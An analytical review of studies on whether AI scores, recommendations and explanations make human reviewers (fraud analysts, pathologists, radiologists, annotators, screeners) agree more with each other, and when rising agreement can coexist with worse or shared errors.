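Neither the conference paper by Amarasinghe and colleagues nor their longer 2022 version reports how often the three analysts agreed with each other or describes a set of payments that all three reviewed. The drop in agreement in the first experiment and the high agreement with LIME therefore have not been replicated.

Martin and colleagues measured how closely the analysts' decisions followed the model's score. When analysts had explanations, the score predicted whether they would call a payment fraudulent with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.73, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. But the paper doesn't report this AUC for analysts who saw only the data, so we can't tell from it whether seeing the score changed analysts' decisions.

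The interviews suggest one reason why explanations might not increase agreement between analysts, which is that each analyst used them differently. One found them useful for pointing to parts of the data, but looked at them closely only if they kept making sense. Another stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and worked much faster as a result. The third read them carefully and double-checked them. The analysts also said that in their normal work, managers often tell them what to aim for, and that this changes with the client and the time of year. Such instructions might bring the analysts' thresholds closer together than explanations do.

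A firmer answer would not have required many more reviews. If showing a score really cut the share of payments on which analysts all agreed from 65% to 45%, an experiment with about 95 shared payments in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is less than a fifth of the 500 payments the analysts reviewed in each condition of the second experiment.

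## Does model assistance make reviewers agree more in medicine and other work?

Several medical studies published in 2026 test agreement better than the fraud experiments did, because groups of readers judged the same 50 or more cases with and without a model. In most of these studies, readers agreed with each other more when they had the model's help, but the effect ranged from no change to a rise to perfect agreement.

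*AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (Solass, Desteffani and colleagues, 2026) tested software that scores stained breast tumours. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that draws a box around any suspected fracture on a child's hip X-ray. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), radiologists used a commercial product that marks and grades suspicious areas of the prostate. A fourth study, led by Max de Grauw at Radboud University Medical Center, examined software that measures tumours on CT scans. Fraunhofer MEVIS, the research institute that developed the software, has published a summary of the study, as has a medical news site in EMJ's *ECR 2026* (2026).

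| Study | Readers | Cases | When readers had AI help | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solass and colleagues, HER2 protein | 2 pathologists | 50 tumours | Second reading, four weeks later | Kappa 0.46 | Kappa 1.00 |
| Solass and colleagues, HER2 protein | 3 medical students | 50 tumours | Second reading, four weeks later | Kappa 0.44 | Kappa 0.78 |
| Huo and colleagues | 5 doctors | 82 X-rays | Second reading, four weeks later | Kappa 0.49 | Kappa 0.61 |
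| Ponsiglione and colleagues | 6 radiologists and trainees | 100 patients | Straight after the first reading | Kappa 0.584 | Kappa 0.573 |
| De Grauw's CT study | 23 radiologists and trainees | 212 patients | One of three conditions | Large differences in 43.4% of cases | Large differences in 28.3% of cases |

### When the software does the measuring

Agreement between reviewers improved most with software that produces the score itself. Treatment for breast cancer depends partly on four proteins in the tumour. For the hormone receptors ER and PR, and for Ki67, a marker of cell growth, a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells that are stained. For HER2, the pathologist looks at how the cells have stained and classes the tumour as negative, equivocal or positive. The software finds the tumour on the slide, classifies its cells and displays a score, which the pathologist can accept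 or change.

| Protein | Pathologists' kappa, without and with AI | Students' kappa, without and with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ER | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.64, 0.80 |
| PR | 0.33, 0.89 | 0.17, 0.81 |
| Ki67 | 0.58, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.92 |
| HER2 | 0.46, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.78 |

The PR figures must have been calculated with more than two categories, although the paper describes them as agreement on whether a tumour is positive or negative. Without the software, the pathologists agreed on 43.8% of tumours. With only two categories, Fleiss' formula puts chance agreement at 50% or more, so kappa would be below zero, but the published value is 0.33. This makes the PR gains hard to compare with the others.

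Without the software, the pathologists agreed on the HER2 class of 35 of 49 tumours (one tumour lacked a score), and with it they agreed on all 49. The 95% confidence interval for that rise of 29 percentage points runs from about 16 to 41 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tumours.

### What a kappa of 1.00 probably means

Both pathologists probably accepted the software's answer on almost every slide. All five readers, students included, gave the same HER2 class as the software for 39 of the 49 tumours. The ICCs for the pathologists' ER, PR and Ki67 percentages rose from 0.97, 0.86 and 0.74 to a rounded 1.00 for all three. Two people estimating by eye would hardly ever match that closely, but they would if each accepted the displayed figure.

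In that case the 1.00 mostly measures how willing the pathologists were to accept the software's score. They would also agree perfectly if they all accepted a wrong score. Solass and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards a number they have just seen.

This kind of agreement can still be useful, because if the software's count is right, a patient gets the same correct result whoever reads the slide. But the study didn't test whether the count was right. The software's HER2 class differed from the hospital's original report for 7 of the 49 tumours, and its Ki67 class differed for 11 of 50. Nobody re-examined those tumours to see which was correct. Two pathologists had signed each original report, as is standard practice at the hospital. A second signature is a much weaker check if both pathologists accept the same number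 from the same program.

### Help from AI and help from an expert

The CT study shows how much the quality of the shared number matters. To follow a cancer over time, radiologists choose certain tumours, add up their longest diameters and compare the total with earlier scans. Under the usual rules (RECIST), a 20% increase in this total normally counts as progression, so a 20% difference between two radiologists could change a patient's treatment.

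Readers worked without help, with the AI's measurements, or with measurements that another radiologist had made earlier. The researchers told them that all the help came from AI. According to EMJ, radiologists' totals differed by more than 20% in 43.4% of cases without help, 28.3% with the AI's measurements and 17.4% with the radiologist's. The radiologist's measurements must have been easier to agree on, since readers didn't know they came from a human colleague and so couldn't have trusted them more for that reason.

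A likely reason is that readers left more of the radiologist's measurements unchanged. When a measurement looks wrong, some readers will correct it and others won't, and the corrections will differ in size. A poor starting measurement can therefore create disagreement, although the AI's measurements were good enough to reduce it overall.

Fraunhofer MEVIS reports that AI help also raised agreement on the final RECIST category by 7.7% and cut reading time by about a third. But measurements of individual tumours varied slightly more around the reference standard with AI help, by 1.3 mm. Errors on individual tumours can cancel out when a reader adds up the measurements, and readers who start from the same slightly wrong measurement can agree more while becoming less accurate.

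Measurement software can do little to improve agreement between readers who already agree closely. In *AI-assisted [18F]FDG PET/CT quantification*, two readers measured lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, on scans that show where tissue takes up sugar. Their ICC for total tumour volume rose from 0.91 without AI to 0.95 with it, while their ICC for the greatest distance between tumours fell from 0.97 to 0.95. Neither change was statistically significant.

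### When readers keep their first answer

AI help doesn't always make reviewers agree more, even when there is room for improvement. The six readers in the prostate study started with a kappa of 0.584, higher than the pathologists' 0.46 for HER2 but far from perfect. With AI help, their kappa was almost unchanged at 0.573.

The readers used PI-RADS, a scale from 1 to 5 for how likely a scan is to show significant cancer. They scored each scan alone, then immediately looked at the AI's findings and could revise the score. They changed only 35 of their 600 scores (6%), so agreement between readers could not change much.

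The design may have contributed to this, since readers who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Ponsiglione and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Winkel and colleagues that used the same software but separated the two readings by a washout period. In that study, kappa for whether a scan scored 4 or more rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The two studies also used different versions of the PI-RADS scale and different reference standards, so the washout period may not be the reason for the different results.

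The readers may also have been right to ignore the advice. They lowered 15 scores after seeing the AI's findings, and five of those belonged to patients with significant cancer. They raised eight scores from 2, and only one of those patients had significant cancer. So 12 of these 23 changes went in the wrong direction.

### Ambiguous categories

A score of 3 on the PI-RADS scale means the scan is equivocal. Kappa for that category was 0.186 without AI and 0.133 with it. For category 5, the highest, it was 0.735 without AI and 0.720 with it. The fall for category 3 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the AI helped readers agree on which scans were equivocal.

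The breast study also had borderline cases, and the software helped a great deal with them. This may be because those cases were borderline for a different reason. A tumour counts as positive for Ki67 if more than 15% of its cells are stained. The only difficulty is counting them, so reviewers who accept the software's count will reach the same answer. A radiologist who gives a prostate scan a 3 is unsure what the scan shows. A model's opinion may reduce one radiologist's doubt but not another's, and they can't resolve their disagreement by counting.

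If this is correct, a fraud score should increase agreement less than a cell count does, because analysts still have to decide what to do about a doubtful payment.

### Who changes their mind

Less experienced readers usually change their assessments more often. In the prostate study, the two trainees changed 19 scores, the two radiologists with moderate experience changed nine, and the two experts changed seven.

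The hip fracture study shows how AI help can raise agreement in a mixed group. Its five readers were two senior radiologists, a junior radiologist and two emergency doctors. With AI help, the seniors' accuracy barely changed, but the other three improved from 73% to 82% on average, which brought them closer to the seniors. Agreement among all five rose from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.61, although the paper's abstract seems to attribute this rise to the junior readers alone.

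Fewer mistakes alone could explain the 0.12 rise in kappa. If the five readers had made mistakes independently of each other, at the rates in the paper, their expected kappa would be 0.29 without the AI and 0.45 with it, a rise of 0.16. The actual kappas were higher in both conditions, presumably because doctors tend to find the same X-rays difficult. This is a better kind of agreement than the pathologists' 1.00, because here a reference standard shows that accuracy rose too.

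An AI tool can make readers agree more even if it is no better than they are. Among the radiologists who looked for fractures in children with fragile bones, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used a tool that found fewer fractures than they did.

Experts don't always resist the software either. The pathologists' kappa for HER2 rose by 0.54 and the students' by 0.34, and EMJ reports that the CT study's results were similar for readers at different levels of experience. Experts may be more willing to accept a machine's count or measurement than its diagnosis, because accepting a diagnosis means giving up work that took years to learn rather than a chore such as counting cells.

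### Estimating apartment prices

The New York apartment experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues shows that a computer can make people's estimates more similar without giving them an answer. Members of the public first practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. They then estimated the prices of 30 more from facts such as floor area, number of rooms and monthly fees. Finally, they reviewed their estimates in one of five ways, chosen at random.

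One group went through the apartments one at a time with no help, and another did the same with a model's price estimate. The other three groups compared apartments in pairs. For one of these groups, the computer picked the pairs at random. For the other two, it picked pairs that the participant had ranked differently from most people. One of those two groups got no explanation of why the pairs were picked, and the other was told how most people would rank them.

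| How people reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Average move towards the true price | Average move towards other people's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time, no help | 29% | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| One at a time, with the model's price | 67% | $105,000 | $122,000 |
| Random pairs | 29% | under $1,000 | −$8,000 |
| Pairs ranked differently from most people | 39% | $33,000 | $26,000 |
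| The same kind of pairs, with the majority's ranking | 43% | $28,000 | $26,000 |

Showing people the model's price or either kind of selected pair made them more accurate and more consistent. Random pairs and a second look with no help improved neither. Telling people how the majority would rank a pair added no detectable benefit, possibly because they could guess the ranking once they saw the two apartments side by side.

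To select the pairs, the researchers asked 800 other people which of two apartments cost more, then trained a model to predict the majority's choice. The model never saw a real price, but its rankings matched the real order of prices 88.5% of the time, because most people can tell which of two apartments is more expensive. An organisation could use this method where no reference standard exists, as long as the majority is usually right, but the method would also spread any prejudice the majority shares.

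Showing the model's price had a much larger effect in dollars, but showing the selected pairs helped people rank the apartments just as well. Under each of these three methods, the share of pairs that people ranked wrongly fell by about 5 percentage points. Comparing apartments can reduce pattern noise, but it can't reveal that all of someone's estimates are too low. Participants tended to guess too low at first, and the model's prices could correct that. People who reviewed pairs also had less opportunity to improve, since the same apartment could appear in up to three pairs and others might not appear.

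Like the prostate radiologists, these participants saw the model's answer after giving their own, yet they changed 67% of their price estimates. Having just given an answer therefore doesn't always stop people from changing it. These participants had just seen how inaccurate their practice guesses were, and they had no professional reputation to protect, so estate agents might have changed far fewer estimates.

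### When advice is often wrong

The apartment model was fairly accurate, with an average error of $143,200. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also ran a pilot study on a harder task, predicting criminal risk, with advice that was right only 58% of the time. The advice had no significant overall effect on agreement. It increased agreement on some cases and reduced it on others, typically those where people had been right before bad advice led some of them to the wrong answer.

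Wrong advice reduces agreement most when only some people follow it. Suppose ten people all judge a case correctly, so all 45 pairs of them agree. If wrong advice then persuades four of them, only 21 pairs agree. If it persuades all ten, all 45 pairs agree on the wrong answer.

Fraud analysts may be in this position, because they see the payments on which the model is least reliable and differ in how much they trust it. If agreement really fell in the first fraud experiment when analysts saw the score, this could be one reason.

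### Do scores narrow the gaps between officials?

Organisations often adopt scores partly so that outcomes don't depend on which official handles a case. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where small teams decide which child protection reports to investigate. From December 2021, teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. The researchers used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report, to estimate the score's effect.

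In the study, teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often assigned low-risk families to a less intrusive track. The effects were modest and faded over the months, even as teams seemed to consult the score more often.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that such tools can reduce inconsistent decisions, but they mainly measured whether decisions moved closer to the score. They don't estimate whether the gaps between supervisors narrowed. For many of the meetings, the county's records name the supervisor who led them, so researchers could compare how much investigation rates varied between supervisors with and without the score.

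Even the evidence that decisions moved towards the score is uncertain. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. The meetings evidently differed in other ways, and nobody can check whether the gap existed before the tool, because the earlier records don't reliably separate morning from afternoon meetings. The paper also describes no increase in investigations of higher-risk reports, but its estimates imply that having the score available raised the investigation rate for reports labelled "high" risk by 2 to 5 percentage points.

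Other field studies give little reason to expect officials to agree more just because they see the same score. At the Allegheny hotline, senior and junior screeners who saw the same score still investigated at different rates. Child protection teams also have to consider the allegation, which the score leaves out, whereas a pathologist who accepts a cell count has most of what they need to classify the tumour.

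### Small panels, missing studies and unusual cases

The pathologists' perfect agreement comes from just two people at one hospital. If a third pathologist had rejected the software's HER2 class for ten of the 49 tumours while the other two accepted it every time, average agreement between pairs would have been 86%.

In the breast and hip studies, the reading with AI always came second, so practice may have contributed to the gains. Practice seems less likely to have helped the pathologists, who score these proteins as part of their normal work, than the students, whose only pathology training was a two-hour session before the first reading.

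Publication bias probably makes the overall pattern look better than it is. A study in which readers agree more is easier to present as a success, and a product's developers have an interest in seeing it published. Some of the breast study's authors work for the company that makes the software, and Fraunhofer MEVIS developed the CT software it writes about. The prostate and lymphoma studies show that null results do get published, but they don't show how many others were never published.

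The choice of cases also matters. The breast and prostate studies took consecutive eligible patients, which protects against picking cases that suit the software. In the hip study, 26 of the 82 X-rays showed a fracture, far more than an emergency department would normally see. If only one X-ray in twenty had shown a fracture, and the readers had made independent mistakes at the same rates as in the study, their kappa would have risen from 0.08 to 0.16. That is half the rise expected with the study's own mix of X-rays, even though the doctors' error rates would have improved by the same amount.

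## What do explanations add to a score?

The hip and prostate systems gave their verdicts and marked suspicious areas on the image at the same time, so those studies can't show whether the marks had an effect of their own. An explanation could change agreement between reviewers in several ways, and these lead to different results when the model is wrong.

Suppose a model gives a legitimate payment a high fraud score because its data wrongly describe a five-year-old card as new. The explanation lists "new card" as the main reason.

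| What the explanation does | Why reviewers might agree more | What happens to the honest payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directs everyone to the same evidence | They stop relying on different parts of the page | They catch the mistake if they check the card's history, and share it if they don't |
| Supplies a shared criterion | They all learn to treat new cards as suspicious | They apply the same rule to the same false fact and reject the payment |
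| Persuades them to follow the model | Their decisions move towards the score | More of them reject it. They agree more if nearly all are persuaded, and less if only some are |
| Gives them grounds to reject the score | They notice the same flaw | More of them approve it. They agree more if most notice the flaw, and less if only a few do |

An explanation may affect people in several ways at once, so a rise in agreement isn't enough to tell which one caused it. An explanation that persuades people will lead them to follow the model more often whether the model is right or wrong, while one that helps them judge the score will lead them to follow the model less often when it is wrong.

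### Reasoning without the answer

One way to isolate an explanation's effect is to show it without the answer it supports. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) did this in *ReasonScaffold* with annotators, who label text for research. Four annotators per task labelled 500 remarks from conversations. One task was to label each remark positive, negative or neutral, and the other was to decide whether it expressed an opinion.

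In the first pass, the annotators had only the guidelines and didn't know there would be a second. In the second, they reviewed each remark again with a language model's step-by-step reasoning and its own examples of each category, but not its label. The researchers told them to change an answer only if the reasoning helped them notice something they had missed or clarified a borderline case.

| Task | Kappa before | Kappa after | Labels changed |
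| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74% |
| Opinion | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.05% |

The rise in kappa is surprisingly large for so few changes. If each annotator changes 0.74% of their labels, agreement between two annotators can rise by at most about 1.5 percentage points. For that to raise kappa by 0.22, chance agreement must have been about 93% or more, so at least 96% of the labels fell into one category. Two annotators would then have disagreed about at most eight of the 500 remarks at first, and about one or none afterwards. The rise to 0.98 therefore reflects a change in a handful of remarks, and the same calculation for opinions gives at most about ten.

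The reasoning may have clarified those few cases, as Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava suggest, and the model's examples could have given the annotators the same idea of where one category ends and another begins. But the annotators may also have worked out the model's answer from its reasoning and adopted it. The researchers point out that labels changed in both directions, for example from negative to positive and the reverse. That could also have happened if the annotators followed the model, because its reasoning would favour different labels for different remarks.

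The study also had no group that took a second look without seeing the reasoning. In the apartment experiment, a second look alone didn't bring people's answers closer together, but that was a different task. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava didn't measure whether the labels were correct, and they acknowledge that the reasoning may have given the annotators a shared bias.

### Did annotators guess the hidden answer?

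An earlier study, *Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023), checked whether annotators moved towards a model's label when they saw its explanation but not the label itself. Eleven volunteers decided from the captions of 200 Instagram posts whether each post was sponsored. Seven worked without explanations and eight worked with them, including four who did both. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and they listed telling words, such as a brand's name, and gave a sentence or two of reasoning.

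The group with explanations had a Krippendorff's alpha 15.65% higher, in relative terms, than the group without them. Everyone agreed on 54.5% of posts in the group with explanations, compared with 46.5% in the other. The two groups contained different people, which could account for some of the gap, but alpha also rose from 0.67 to 0.73 among the four people who worked both with and without explanations. They had seen the posts before, so repetition may have helped.

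The explanations seem to have revealed GPT-3.5's hidden label to those four people and moved them towards it. Their majority decision matched that label on 78.5% of posts without explanations and 87% with them. They called about the same share of posts sponsored each time (53% and 54.5%), so a general tendency to see more advertising doesn't explain the change.

The explanations may also have passed the model's bias on to reviewers. Bertaglia and colleagues wanted to find undisclosed adverts, so they had told GPT-3.5 to lean towards "sponsored" in uncertain cases. The group with explanations labelled 59.8% of posts as sponsored, compared with 54.6% in the group without them. For two pairs of legal experts, the figures were 66.5% with explanations and 57.3% without.

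The study provides little evidence about whether the extra agreement was on the right answers. Bertaglia and colleagues could check accuracy only on posts that openly disclosed a sponsor, for example with the hashtag "#ad". Accuracy on those posts rose from 90.6% to 93.8%, which is consistent with one more correct answer out of 32.

### A recommendation with and without reasons

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested what written explanations add when reviewers also see the model's answer, as they do in most workplaces. Their field experiment used 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social ventures. The 228 screeners were 72 experts (staff, judges and others connected with MIT Solve) and 156 students and recent graduates. They made 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should go on to the next round.

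GPT-4 assessed each entry against five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the product had at least reached the prototype stage. The other two were judgements about whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The system recommended rejecting an entry if, for any criterion, GPT-4 put the probability that the entry met it below 75%.

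Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI help, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a written rationale. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, including when they hadn't seen it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Entries | No AI help | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
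| Reject on a factual criterion | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Across all entries, screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time without help, 73% with the recommendation and 75% with the rationale as well. The recommendation accounted for nearly all of the increase. The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of judgement, where it raised agreement with the model by 12 percentage points. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

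A likely reason is that screeners could check the factual claims. If an entry is rejected for having no prototype, a screener can look in the application and may find one. There is no single fact to look up when the reason is that the entry isn't good enough, and a well-written argument may persuade a screener who is unsure. Mouse-click data fit this explanation. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on factual grounds and gave its reasons, screeners who clicked around the page more were more likely to override it. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

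These results measure agreement with GPT-4, not agreement among screeners. A rough calculation shows how different the two can be. If a share *p* of screeners reject an entry, the chance that two randomly chosen screeners agree about it is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

For the 17 entries in the last row, this gives 64% without help, 51% with the recommendation and 51% with the rationale. This calculation assumes that screeners were equally likely to reject each of the 17, and real agreement would be higher if some entries were clearly better than others. Still, it shows that the rationale could bring decisions closer to the model's without bringing screeners closer to each other, because they are as divided when 56% reject an entry as when 44% do.

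Written reasons don't seem to have improved screeners' decisions beyond what AI recommendations alone did. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that screeners with either kind of AI help chose better entries than those without it, but that adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement. In a newer version of the research, described in the trade-press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who read the reasons rejected more of the entries that an expert panel wanted to advance.

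### Can explanations reveal mistakes?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, tested explanations on a set of credit decisions, some of them known to be wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications each. An algorithm had decided two correctly and wrongly rejected three. Participants imagined they were the applicant, chose whether to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

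Everyone saw the applicant's profile and one of four randomly assigned explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm used, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the algorithm's exact rule to the third. The table shows how many people correctly challenged each mistake.

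| Mistake | All available data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Listing the features the algorithm used helped people slightly when they could find the mistake by comparing the list with the applicant's profile, as when the algorithm counted a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. The list made people worse at spotting faulty logic, as when the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000. Because the algorithm didn't use income, the list leaves it out and may draw attention away from the one fact people need.

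Another reason, Belton and colleagues suggest, may be that people who know how an algorithm works check whether it followed its own logic without asking whether the logic makes sense. The results support this. The groups that saw the last two explanations differed only in whether they had the rule, and the group with the rule missed more of all three kinds of mistake. But the experiment wasn't designed to test either reason.

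The results also show that one kind of explanation can raise or lower agreement between people. All participants judged the same cases, so the formula used for the screeners needs no extra assumption. When the algorithm gave one feature too much weight, 77% of people who saw all the data answered correctly, so two of them would agree 65% of the time. With the combination and rule, 59% answered correctly and two people would agree 52% of the time. When the algorithm ignored income, the combination and rule reduced the share of correct answers from 51% to 31% but raised agreement from 50% to 57%, because more people accepted the same wrong decision.

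Of the people who saw the features or the rule, 76% to 78% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of those who saw the list of all available data. However, the more confident groups made more mistakes overall.

These participants were members of the public, whereas a loan officer might know that a high income matters. Each kind of mistake also appeared in only one application, so another example could have produced a different result. Because everyone received some explanation, the experiment can't show whether a list of features is better than no explanation.

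### Different explanations of the same score

In these experiments, participants given the same kind of explanation for a case all saw the same explanation. Reviewers who use different software may see different reasons for the same score. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

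Krishna and colleagues measured this in several ways. The simplest is feature agreement, which compares the *k* most important features in two explanations:

feature agreement = number of features in both lists ÷ *k*.

Stricter measures count a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, or if both show it pushing the prediction in the same direction. The direction can differ even when neither method is wrong. Suppose each failed attempt to enter a card's security code adds 20 points to a fraud score. The average customer makes one failed attempt, and this customer made none. A gradient method measures how the score would change if the number of failed attempts rose, so it gives the feature +20. SHAP compares the customer with the average, so it gives the feature −20.

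The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. One was COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records with seven features per defendant. Feature agreement for the top five was fairly high on COMPAS, but two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three, so agreement could not fall below 60%. The methods disagreed more about the features' rank and direction. They also disagreed more on credit data with 20 features, and more still on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

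In the first fraud experiment, the overlap between two lists also depended heavily on which methods produced them, not just on the number of features.

Krishna and colleagues compared explanations, not the decisions of people who used them. Different explanations would probably make reviewers disagree more if the reviewers follow them closely, because each would point to different evidence. Reviewers who mostly ignore explanations would be unaffected.

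Showing everyone both explanations may not solve the problem. When Krishna and colleagues asked people who work with explanation methods how they resolve conflicts between them, 86% of the answers described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing. Conflicts could still be useful as a warning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted. This would help when the AI is wrong, but it could also lead people to reject good advice.

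An organisation can avoid conflicting explanations by giving all reviewers the same explanation method, although they may then all miss what the method misses. Sharing the same language model may not be enough, because it can write different reasons each time. Lane and colleagues avoided this by storing one rationale for each entry and showing it to every screener who saw a rationale.

### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

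Over-reliance means following the model where the reviewer would have been right without it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) calls it the most common problem in experiments on decisions made with AI. Research reviews report mixed evidence on whether explanations help, as designers often hope they will. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava cite a 2024 synthesis by Fok and Weld, *In Search of Verifiability*, which concludes that explanations rarely help people working with AI outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), another review, cites one study in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, correct or not, and another in which explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance.

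The difference may depend on how much work it takes to check the model. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the benefit of getting the answer right. In the studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when a good result paid more.

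This theory fits much of the evidence from the other experiments. FCA participants could catch the false debt record by comparing two entries, and an explanation helped them a little. To find the faulty logic, they had to judge for themselves what makes someone creditworthy, and explanations made them worse at finding it. MIT Solve's screeners could check whether an entry had a prototype more easily than whether it was good enough, and the rationale persuaded them only on matters of judgement. A useful explanation for a fraud analyst might link each reason to the record behind it, so that the analyst can check each one in seconds.

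Over-reliance on AI may not show up in average results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in which explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no detectable gain overall. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but the reanalysis found that this did little harm to their decisions. Their inability to tell which recommendations to follow probably did more harm. If so, telling reviewers to trust the model less would help little unless they also had a better way to spot its mistakes.

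### Feature lists and written reasons

A feature list and a written rationale usually come from different processes. LIME and SHAP calculate their lists from the model's behaviour, while a language model's rationale is additional generated text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that the reasoning language models write out doesn't faithfully represent how they reach their answers. A rationale can still be useful if it mentions a fact the reviewer can check, but it is weak evidence of why the model gave its answer.

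The evidence that explanations make people follow a model more comes mainly from studies of written reasons. The strongest evidence is from the MIT Solve experiment, which compared the same recommendations with and without a rationale. A *Nature Medicine* study of primary care doctors and lay people, reported in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), suggests that adding an explanation to an AI recommendation can sometimes do more harm than good.

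The fraud experiments found no clear benefit from feature lists. The FCA experiment shows that a feature list can affect which mistakes people notice, but it compared the list with another explanation, not with a score alone.

The annotation studies suggest that written explanations can increase agreement among reviewers, but don't show that full sentences are necessary. In the Instagram study, all eight people who used the explanations said the highlighted words helped them, but only three said the written reasoning did. Bertaglia and colleagues note that a method such as LIME could produce similar highlights without a language model. People don't always know what influenced them, so a better test would be to give some annotators only the highlighted words and others only the written reasoning.

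## Can agreement rise while decisions get worse?

Suppose three reviewers each judge 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Their majority is right when at least two of them are, which happens in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases.

If all three reviewers instead copy a model that is right 85% of the time, each improves by five percentage points and they always agree. But their majority vote is also right only 85% of the time, because it counts the model's answer three times.

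The table adds two cases in between, and assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the reviewers' own.

| | Average reviewer is right | Pairs agree | Majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody uses the model | 80% | 68% | 89.6% |
| One reviewer always copies it | 81.7% | 70% | 91.2% |
| Each reviewer copies it in a random half of cases | 82.5% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Everyone always copies it | 85% | 100% | 85% |

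A panel's decisions can therefore get worse even as each member becomes more accurate. If one person decides each case, as in most fraud teams, copying this model raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. Copying becomes a problem when someone asks for another opinion. Three independent reviewers who are each 80% accurate would all get the same case wrong 0.8% of the time, but three who copy the model would all get it wrong 15% of the time.

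According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a majority vote works well only if individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. On cases so misleading that each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among three reviewers is right 35% of the time.

Agreement can also rise because individual decisions get worse. In the FCA's credit experiment, when the algorithm had ignored a large income, showing people its exact rule made them less likely to be correct and more likely to agree with the algorithm.

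### Six cancers that the model missed

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors among eight French pathologists. Each pathologist read 115 slides of larynx (voice box) tissue once with AI help and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. They classed the tissue as free of dysplasia (abnormal growth that can turn into cancer), low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive cancer. The AI showed a diagnosis, a confidence score and a heatmap.

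With AI help, the average kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736. The pathologists also found more of the cancers, 88.8% instead of 82.7%. Across 312 readings of the 39 slides with cancer, misses fell from about 54 to 35.

The AI missed six of the 39 cancers, and 19 of the pathologists' 35 misses were on those six slides. The pathologists missed the cancer in 40% of their readings of those slides, compared with 6% for the other 33. Much of that gap must come from the six slides themselves, which had crushed tissue, awkwardly angled cuts or cancer growing under a normal surface. The same pathologist seems to have found the cancer without AI in only five of the 19 missed readings.

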